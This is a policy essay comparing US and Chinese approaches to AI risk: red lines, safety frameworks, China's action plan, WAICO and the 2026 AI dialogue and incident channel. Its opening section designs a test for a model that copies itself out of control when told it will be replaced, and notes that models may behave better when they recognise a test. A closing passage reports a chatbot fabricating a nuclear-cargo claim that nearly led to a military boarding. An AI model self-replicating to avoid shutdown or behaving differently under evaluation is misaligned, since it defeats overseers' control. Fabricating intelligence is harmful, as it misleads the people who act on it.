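The two groups had drawn the line in different places; the models had not become weaker in the meantime. The Fudan researchers counted a model as crossing the line if it copied itself, at a person's request, on a computer that already held its files. That takes some skill, but many computer programs can copy a folder, and the person who asked for the copy had arguably approved it. The Beijing signatories were concerned about a model that copies itself when nobody wants it to, and whose copy nobody can delete.

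A threshold for that danger could be built in four steps. The numbers here are only an illustration.

1. **Define the event.** The model starts a working copy of itself on a machine outside its developer's control, and no person has authorised or helped it.
2. **Build the test.** Engineers set up a closed network that imitates the internet, with rented computers and payment accounts. They give the model an ordinary task and tell it that they will soon replace it. To succeed, it must obtain its own files, acquire computing power, start the copy and keep the copy running after the original shuts down.
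3. **Set the levels.** If the model can complete each stage separately when asked, it has reached the warning level. If it completes the whole chain unasked, even once, it has crossed the red line.
4. **Attach a response to each level.** At the warning level, the developer restricts access to the model and guards its files more closely. At the red line, it stops.

Even then, a clean result does not rule out escape. A model that would escape in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent runs without doing so. The engineers need about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, and a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

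Self-improvement, the other half of the same red line, is harder still. The Beijing signatories required both human approval and human assistance. The Global Call's example requires only "explicit human authorization", and only when a system improves itself "significantly". According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If an engineer approves the training run and the model does everything else, the project would satisfy the Global Call's example but probably cross the Beijing line, because no human would have assisted. Zhipu signed the Global Call, so it has not broken a promise.

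### What developers say they will do

The Shanghai framework has two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the framework classes as intolerable. The two lines create three zones, each with its own response. The nearest American equivalent is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 edition set two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

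| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | OpenAI, April 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | Green zone: release the model and keep monitoring it | No special safeguards under this framework |
| First threshold | Yellow line: strengthen safeguards and control who can use it | High: put safeguards in place before release |
| Second threshold | Red line: suspend development, release or both | Critical: safeguards during development as well |
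| Self-replication | Tested, with its own result | A subject for research, with no set threshold |

The structures are similar enough for an engineer to translate one into the other. But the Shanghai framework might require stopping a model that could copy itself out of a laboratory, while at OpenAI the same model would trigger a fixed response only if it also reached one of the company's thresholds for something else.

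OpenAI's strongest commitment is also conditional. The Global Call quotes the company's rule for a model with a critical level of cyberattack capability, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI therefore draws the line, decides whether it has crossed it, chooses the penalty and judges when its safeguards are good enough to end the halt.

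The Shanghai framework has a similar weakness. It is voluntary, and a research laboratory would lose less from a suspension than Alibaba or Zhipu would. If Chinese regulators adopted it, outsiders would have more reason to expect a halt. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. The two governments could therefore accept the same threshold and still distrust each other's test results.

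### Liu Chong's objection

Some Chinese experts would rather not begin with red lines. One is Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. He made his case days after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim, which cited an article in the South China Morning Post.

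Liu argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants a system that follows changes in risk and adjusts the level of response to match, in place of an abstract red line. He would also put mutual understanding before comprehensive rules. The two countries would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to share core technology or model parameters. What they do need, in his view, is a common vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers can all use to answer three questions:

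- How much independent action by an AI system amounts to dangerous autonomy?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training?

The idea suits Chinese administrative habits. Chinese weather services issue storm warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and local officials know what they must do at each colour. TC260 already grades AI risks in five levels and AI incidents in four. At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, as Tsinghua CISS reported.

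Liu's third question still involves a red line, because two governments that agree on when a developer should stop training have agreed on a limit, whatever they call it. His objection is really to red lines with no measurement attached, and the Beijing statement is open to that objection. The Shanghai framework already combines a graded response with a fixed stopping point at the highest level.

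Some Americans hold nearly the same view. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, suggested that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI that would oblige them to slow down. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines until confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust", and begin with exchanges on how each side assesses its models. Liu would postpone red lines because the technology is still changing, and Brookings because the two governments don't trust each other, but an official could accept either reason and still begin with those exchanges.

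Liu's proposal partly seeks an advantage. He says a few leading companies should not decide the direction of AI governance, and that American companies should go first in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. He has a point, since OpenAI set the thresholds in its own framework. But the companies with the most to disclose are American, and a White House that wants to protect America's lead would see going first as a concession.

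Fixed limits raise the same suspicions as a slowdown. A cap on capability set just above the level American companies had reached would let Chinese companies catch up, while a cap set below that level would keep China behind them. CNA quotes a China Daily editorial that compared the American companies' plans for a slowdown to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

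### The case for fixed limits

Defenders of red lines reply first that some mistakes can't be corrected. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, warned that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". A graded system assumes that officials will see the risk rising and have time to respond. Storm warnings rise through blue and yellow before they reach red, but a new model might go from harmless to dangerous in a single training run.

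*Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, described something similar in November 2026, according to jacquesthibs. It warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. If this could happen as fast as *Qiushi* suggests, Liu's argument from rapid change also works against him, because officials may not have time to move from one level of response to the next.

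Zeng and colleagues argue instead that red lines are needed because engineers may fail to give AI good values. A red line should keep the damage below catastrophe even when a system's internal safeguards have broken down. This requires people to set limits in advance, assuming the system can't be trusted. It also requires constant monitoring, so Zeng and colleagues would want much of the early warning system that Liu proposes, backed by a prohibition.

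A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will find reasons to call its risk "considerable" when it should say "major", and a government that fears falling behind may agree. A limit written down beforehand makes that harder, but not impossible. Obama's critics say he set a red line on chemical weapons in Syria and then failed to enforce it.

The organisers of the Global Call argue that rivals have agreed on prohibitions before. The treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons date from the Cold War, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the later Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical weapons treaty is the best precedent because it came with inspectors. The biological weapons treaty had none, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Inspectors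 for an AI treaty would need access to companies' most valuable models, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other that access.

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan wrote that the most important measures would be domestic, at least for now, and that neither country was likely to do something because the other had promised to do it too. On that view, a red line would matter once each government had written it into the rules for its own companies. Chinese and American engineers could help by comparing tests, so that a model that failed in one country would also fail in the other.

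## China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and the American language of leadership

The American and Chinese governments published AI plans three days apart in July 2025. In the foreword to *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025), Trump wrote of "a new frontier of scientific discovery" in which the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) also begins with AI as a "new frontier", but calls the technology "an international public good that benefits humanity". Much of the practical safety advice in the two plans is compatible, but the language around it makes each government suspicious of the other.

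### The thirteen points

China released the Global Action Plan, a non-binding proposal, at the World AI Conference, which it hosts in Shanghai. Four days later, China sent the plan to the UN Secretary-General with a letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), which the UN circulated to the General Assembly. *A new paradigm* (Liu Dian, 2025), a China Daily commentary, credits the plan to China and "global partners", but neither language version of the plan names any partners.

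Most of the plan's thirteen points are about building AI and using it more widely in industry and public services, with more data centres, better data and shared technical standards. Point 10, on safety, calls on countries to assess risks promptly, grade AI systems, test them, share information about threats, prepare for emergencies and trace AI services to prevent misuse. TC260 had already recommended nearly all of these measures to Chinese companies in Framework 1.0.

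Point 12, on help for developing countries, contains a more unusual safety proposal. The plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would let one country accept the results of another's tests. Such a platform would be very useful between China and the United States, but the plan offers it as a form of aid.

The Global Action Plan contains nothing specific about weapons or loss of control over AI. One of its principles is *anquan kekong*, "safety and controllability", but it does not mention human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 was firmer. In it, China asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and called for joint action against terrorists and criminal groups that misuse it. Beijing was still worried about these dangers when the plan came out. Framework 2.0, released seven weeks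 later, warns about runaway AI. The plan was probably written for developing countries, many of which worry more about having too little AI than about losing control of it.

### The Chinese text and the official English

The official English is mostly faithful, but it differs from Xinhua's Chinese text in a few places that affect the meaning.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
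| 也可以是……国际公共产品 (*ye keyi shi … guoji gonggong chanpin*) | "can also be an international public good" | "and an international public good" |
| 其发展的……可控性 (*qi fazhan de … kekongxing*) | the controllability of AI's development | AI's own "controllability" |
| 安全和可靠 (*anquan he kekao*) | "safe and reliable" | "safe, and secure" |
| 威胁信息共享 (*weixie xinxi gongxiang*) | "sharing of threat information" | "the sharing of information" |

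The first difference is the most important. The Chinese version says that AI *can* be a public good, which is a hope about how countries might use it, while the English version says that it already is one, which an American company could take as a claim on its property.

The second difference also appeared in the translations of Xi's 2026 remarks on human control. In the third, the translators used "secure" for *kekao*, although they had used "reliability" earlier in the sentence. They were matching the English of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology.

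"Threat information" is a cybersecurity term for things like warnings about malicious software. The English sentence also mentions risks and threats, but its wording is looser, and an American reader might expect the proposal to cover accidents too.

### Public goods, capacity building and sovereignty

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be stopped from using, like the light from a lighthouse. Commercial AI doesn't meet the second condition, because a company can close a customer's account. Chinese officials use the phrase mainly for things that a government provides to other countries. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). His examples were a UN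 resolution, several Chinese initiatives and a new international organisation. Researchers at Fudan University also count open-source models, training and digital infrastructure as public goods.

Western scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice accepted that AI safety is a global public good, which is a different claim from saying that AI itself is one. A company gives up much less by sharing a method for testing models than by sharing the models. But officials don't always distinguish the two claims. In KBC's *Toward a Shared Future*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that AI itself "is a global public good".

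"Capacity building" (*nengli jianshe*, 能力建设) means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six international groupings, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. A government plan released the same day covers eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The Fudan researchers warn that short training courses and equipment purchases are not enough, and say that aid should not create new technological dependence.

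"Sovereignty" (*zhuquan*, 主权) gives each government final authority over AI within its borders. Under the 2023 Initiative, foreign suppliers must obey local laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. A government could cite this principle against a foreign disinformation campaign or a chatbot that criticises its leaders. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would apply its respect for other cultures to Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

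In his speech, Xi asked countries to keep AI "always under human control", then immediately urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above others'. An American listener would hear a safety promise followed by a complaint about chip controls. The party weakened that complaint by putting its own clause on AI safety in a chapter on national security.

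### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about a new international institution. The English text describes an institution "to govern AI", while the Chinese wording is closer to "an AI governance institution". The organisation Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 Shanghai conference had "cooperation" in its name instead of "governance".

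That November, Xi promoted the idea of a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, which Trump did not attend. According to Dawn, Xi said the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community".

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. The official summary of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session used the same three adjectives, so a phrase from Chinese party politics is now part of an international agreement.

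The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists no members of the G7 group of rich democracies or the European Union. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation now had 38 founding members and was still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

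Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is independent of the UN. This fits awkwardly with the Global Action Plan, in which China wants the UN to be the "main channel" (*zhu qudao*, 主渠道) for digital governance. China responds that the new body supports the UN's work, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems to agree. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

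WAICO's planned work is mostly about development. Klerk.ru lists technology exchange, joint research, education, the use of AI in industry and medicine, and the alignment of national strategies. Guo promised that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect models or punish companies.

### The two plans side by side

The US AI Action Plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Several of its safety measures resemble those in point 10 of the Chinese plan.

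| Subject | Global Action Plan | US AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks | Build up the science of AI evaluation; test frontier models for national security risks |
| Understanding models | Improve interpretability, transparency and safety | Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Security | Share threat information; follow secure development standards | Create a centre for sharing threat information; promote "secure-by-design" AI |
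| Emergencies | Develop emergency responses | Improve the government's response to AI incidents |
| Open models | Support open-source communities and give them safety guidelines | Encourage open models "founded on American values" |
| Biological risk | Prevent misuse in general | Screen orders for synthetic DNA; test models for biological risks |

The two plans match least on biological risk. A Chinese official looking for common ground on it would do better to cite TC260's Framework, which explicitly covers biological weapons. The two governments want similar interpretability research, but for different reasons. The American plan raises the concern that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, while the Chinese plan treats interpretability as part of AI safety.

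Evaluation is also harder to share than the table suggests. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the American plan includes testing Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives. An American laboratory could exchange methods with China for detecting whether a model gives help with pathogens, but Beijing would not recognise a test that failed a model for following Chinese law.

The passages on who should benefit from AI have much less in common.

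| Subject | Global Action Plan | US AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AI as an international public good | "global AI dominance" |
| Other countries | Help developing countries build their own capacity | Export American AI to "Allies and Partners" |
| Limits on technology | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Strengthen export controls on chips |
| Sharing | "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources" | Prevent adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation |
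| International bodies | Use the UN as the main channel | "Counter Chinese Influence" |

The American wording comes from the official *AI Action Plan* website and the plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces. The introduction also calls the plan a "roadmap to victory". In *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

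These aims are closer than the vocabulary suggests, because both governments want other countries to adopt their technology. The United States plans to export complete packages of hardware, models and software to allies, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese systems. A country that accepts what China calls capacity building, or what the United States calls exports, may find it expensive to change suppliers later.

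China's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology and doesn't define the term. Either government could call its best chips or models sensitive and still claim to support the principle.

### How Chinese analysts hear "frontier" and "existential risk"

In the English version of her article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS criticises American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" and argues that whoever defines AI's risks gains power over standards and markets. She also sees self-interest in European talk of "trustworthy AI", which draws on Europe's experience with data protection, and in companies' emphasis on the safety problems they are best at solving.

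She still wants technical research and safeguards against the dangers, but she considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer to see different models of governance tested through competition.

Official texts only partly support her reading of the American terms. "Frontier" does direct attention to the companies with the most advanced models, and the US AI Action Plan treats them as partners in testing. But the Trump administration justifies its plan in terms of national security and winning, not "existential risk." That phrase is more common among scientists and some AI companies, and Chinese analysts who attribute it to Washington are describing a debate in which the current government plays little part.

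"Frontier" (*qianyan*, 前沿) is also becoming a less distinctively American term. Chinese companies promised to guard against frontier AI risks in their 2025 pledge, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the word in the title of its risk framework. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the DigiChina forum that Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and pays more attention now that they are approaching the frontier. As Chinese models advance, "frontier risk" will also refer to risks that Chinese companies are responsible for.

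Other commentators are harsher. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who said Washington wanted to use the September talks to push through global rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. The American plan gives this claim some support. As quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, it says American officials should advocate international approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But the plan also opposes new rules. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* suggests the plan's drafters were more annoyed by "burdensome regulations" from international bodies than by Chinese influence there. If Washington does intend to lock in its lead, the plan relies much more on export controls and sales than on global regulation to do so.

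### How Washington hears "global governance"

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year, the United States called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive".

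Kratsios was addressing the UN as a whole, but American analysts have made a similar argument about China. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes the Global Action Plan as part of a strategy "designed to ensure China's dominance in AI governance". In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States to set the terms of AI governance, though she noted that China's earlier technology organisations had not been very successful.

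The Chinese plan contains little evidence of "centralized control". It mostly uses verbs such as encourage, support and explore. It proposes no licences, inspectors or penalties, and it calls for respect for national sovereignty. The nearest thing to a central rule is a call for a "unified computing power standard system". American readers have more reason to worry about the 2023 phrase "an institution to govern AI", but the organisation China eventually founded has no comparable role in published accounts.

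There is clearer evidence that China is seeking influence. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary of its treaty. A host government with money for training and equipment will have a large say in what the members discuss. China could gain that influence without controlling anyone's models, but Kratsios's phrase conflates influence with control.

The standard Chinese translation of "governance" in "global governance" is *zhili* (治理), which can also mean bringing a river or pollution under control. English-speaking diplomats often choose "governance" because it sounds looser than "government", but the Trump administration still understands it in the stronger sense.

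Both governments also appeal to national independence. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington argued that countries should keep control over their own AI policies, which is very close to what China means by sovereignty. But China uses the principle against foreign pressure and unwelcome content, while the United States uses it against UN oversight. According to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, Kratsios also told the UN that the United States would lead in AI "in perpetuity", a claim that a Chinese diplomat could strongly object to while agreeing with his defence of sovereignty.

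### Texts that both governments accepted

The United States and China once agreed on stronger language. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, whether deliberate or unintentional, and mentions cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. It gives the developers of the most powerful systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

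China therefore accepted "frontier" in an official text two years before Dong criticised it. The declaration gave extra duties to the leading companies, most of them American. Dong could reply that this put them at the centre of attention, but extra duties do not seem to favour them. The declaration avoided the word "existential" and acknowledged developing countries' need for capacity building, which may have made it easier for Beijing to sign. It set no capability thresholds and created no duty to report accidents.

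In 2024 each country led a nonbinding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and both passed without a vote. The American one, adopted in March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. The Chinese one, adopted in July with American support, promoted international cooperation on capacity building.

China and the United States each got their preferred terms into a UN resolution and accepted the other's. They reached this compromise by leaving out of both resolutions military AI and what would happen if a company lost control of a model. The American resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" by a list of qualities, including reliability and respect for human rights, but gives no test for them. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Beijing can quote that phrase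 against American export controls, and Washington can reply that the resolution is non-binding and did not change them.

This exchange did not last. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that included the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Britain and the new American administration refused to sign it.

A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi AI Impact Summit's declaration, which called for secure, trustworthy and robust AI and relied on voluntary cooperation. Kratsios repeated at the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. He evidently distinguished endorsing a voluntary text from accepting an international authority.

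China supported the UN's scientific panel on AI in point 11 of the Global Action Plan, and a month later the General Assembly set out the panel's terms in resolution 79/325. The panel can assess evidence and publish reports but has no power over governments or companies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members, and the United States was one of two countries to vote against them.

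## "Super intelligence" and "AI incidents" in the government talks of 2026

After Geneva, the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risks for more than two years. When the talks resumed in 2026, the two governments soon agreed that each should be able to warn the other about serious incidents, but they did not agree on what to call the technology.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

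| Date | Meeting or speech | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Separate summaries and no joint text |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
| 20–23 September 2026 | Trade teams meet in New York and Washington | First session of the dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | Both governments announce the dialogue and a channel for incidents |
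| 10 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks in New York | He describes what he expects from the dialogue |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Xi calls for coordination on AI's safety risks |

In May, Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina, but they took about four months to start.

Different officials are now in charge of the dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that diplomats from the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, while the National Security Council and State Department led the American one. The 2026 dialogue is part of the trade talks between Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

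He and Bessent meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt talks about runaway AI. They have tried to avoid repeating Geneva, where the Chinese side turned the conversation to export controls. The Chinese blogger Wang Zhiyuan reported on the technology site Huxiu that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the September agenda.

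Both governments promised another round in November. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but the published accounts describe a conversation between the presidents and no separate session on AI. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November and were still working out the agenda and attendees. This report does not show whether the round took place or what officials said there.

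### The two lists of results

Trump began promoting the new name to other countries before Xi arrived. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he said he hoped they would adopt "super intelligence" too. Four days later he explained to reporters, "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Each government then published its own list of what the summit had achieved. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as The Korea Times reported it, and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

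| Item | White House | China, official English |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
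| The name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The first four items are so similar that the two teams had probably agreed on a common text, and each then used its own name for the technology. Each also put its own country first, as governments usually do. Only the last item is a real disagreement, because it concerns something Xi is supposed to have agreed to.

The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 26 September with a three-sentence written answer, which the party journal *Qiushi* reprinted. The ministry confirmed that the presidents had discussed AI in depth, using the usual Chinese term for it, *rengong zhineng* (人工智能). It said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American *tifa*. It also noted that the technology was still developing and invited all parties to talk further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识, *xunqiu gongshi*).

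The ministry was politely declining the name. By saying it respected the American wording, it treated that wording as American, and it would not have needed to seek consensus on a name the presidents had already agreed on. But as Mint pointed out, China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. Trump himself had written only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, which is much less than agreeing to use it. Xi may have said something polite that the White House then recorded as a commitment.

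*Tifa* is also the word for the party's set phrases. It can simply mean "way of putting it", so the ministry was not necessarily treating "super intelligence" as American doctrine, but Chinese officials know how much a *tifa* can matter. English readers can't see the word because Xinhua's translators used "choice of the term" in Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

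Each government also used its preferred name when reporting what the other's president said. In the Chinese account of the White House meeting, which Sputnik's Chinese service carried, Trump says that *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence") matters to the future of humanity. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he also asks for more cooperation on "artificial intelligence". Neither government's summary is good evidence of which words the other's leader used.

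On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Indian newspaper Maalai Malar reported that he allowed 60 days for a legal definition. Counting from the signing, that period ends on 28 November, one day after the planned date of the next round of talks. American officials therefore have to prepare for an "SI Dialogue" before the legal definition of SI is due.

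### "Super intelligence" in Chinese

Chinese media translate the American name as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). Trump's argument for the name does not apply in Chinese, so even a Chinese official who accepted it would have no reason to change the Chinese term. *Rengong* (人工), the word for "artificial" in that term, means made or done by people, as in the Chinese for "artificial lake" or "artificial respiration", and does not suggest that something is fake.

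The translation also removes the only visible difference between the administration's name, "super intelligence", and the older technical term "superintelligence", which AI researchers use for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so *chaoji zhineng* can mean either. Some English-language news reports already write the American name as one word, including Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. 世界新聞網's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會*, from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, uses a different translation, *chaoji zhihui* (超級智慧). *Zhihui*, the standard word for intelligence in Taiwan, can also mean "wisdom".

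Both meanings of "superintelligence" appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, uses the word for machines a thousand times smarter than people and finds it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of them. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to ban "artificial superintelligence". Trump uses the word for AI in general when he says he is proud that the United States leads the world in superintelligence. Ansari does not mean the word in that broader sense, which would include software such as spam filters.

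The confusion could affect an agreement in two ways. A Chinese official who took "SI incidents" in the technical sense might conclude that the channel was for machines that don't exist yet, and see no need to report a problem with an ordinary model. Later, the two governments might want to limit superintelligence in the technical sense, but they no longer share a word for it, because American official documents now use the old one for everything from chatbots to learning thermostats.

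For now, both governments gain from leaving the matter open. Trump can tell Americans that Xi accepted his preferred name, and American officials can follow the executive order without reopening the agreement. China avoids offending him and doesn't have to rename its laws, its Framework or the international organisation it has just founded. It also avoids adopting a name that Trump uses when he boasts of being ahead of China. This does little harm as long as both sides treat the names as synonyms. One sentence in the first technical document would be enough to establish that, and neither president would have to change his vocabulary.

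### What the incident channel is for

American and Chinese accounts agree on the channel's general purpose, which is to let one government warn the other quickly. They differ on what would prompt a government to use it.

| Source | Description of the channel | What would trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Talks of 20 September, according to 联合早报's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* | A mechanism for notification | Major AI incidents that reach the level of national security |
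| Bessent on CNBC, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal | An emergency hotline | AI safety incidents; he named runaway agents and non-state actors as risks to discuss |
| The two governments' lists | A bilateral communication channel | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" |
| Bessent's November speech, according to The Straits Times | A direct channel for alerts | "Serious incidents" |
| The same speech, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) | A channel for notifying risks (风险通报渠道, *fengxian tongbao qudao*) | A risk, perhaps before any harm |

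The last two descriptions are of the same speech, but they would produce different notices. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in its model before anyone has exploited it, it has found a risk, but there has been no incident. The Chinese reporter changed another of Bessent's phrases. Bessent expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models, a term Americans understand as advice. The Chinese report used *guifan* (规范), "norms" or "specifications", a word that Chinese authorities use in the titles of technical rules.

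The official list uses *shijian* (事件) for "incident". The word means an event of some importance, intended or not. Like the English "incident", it covers a malfunction, a crime and a hostile act by a state. *Shigu* (事故), "accident", would have excluded attacks. The broader word is useful in a channel meant for the hours before anyone knows which kind of event has happened.

Chinese analysts have suggested several kinds of event. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other, according to aisafetychina. Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes as risks that cross borders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan includes fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure. An official could recognise most of these, but deepfakes and fraud happen every day, too often for the two governments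 to contact each other about each case.

Counts of AI incidents depend heavily on the definition used. Wang Zhiyuan cites a Stanford University report that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, and a British research group, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI loss of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If both governments reported every case on CLTR's list, the officials on duty would soon stop paying attention.

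Wang also recounts a near miss that Xiao might have had in mind, citing a CNN report based on four sources. In spring 2026 an analyst at the US military's special operations command used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report with the false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

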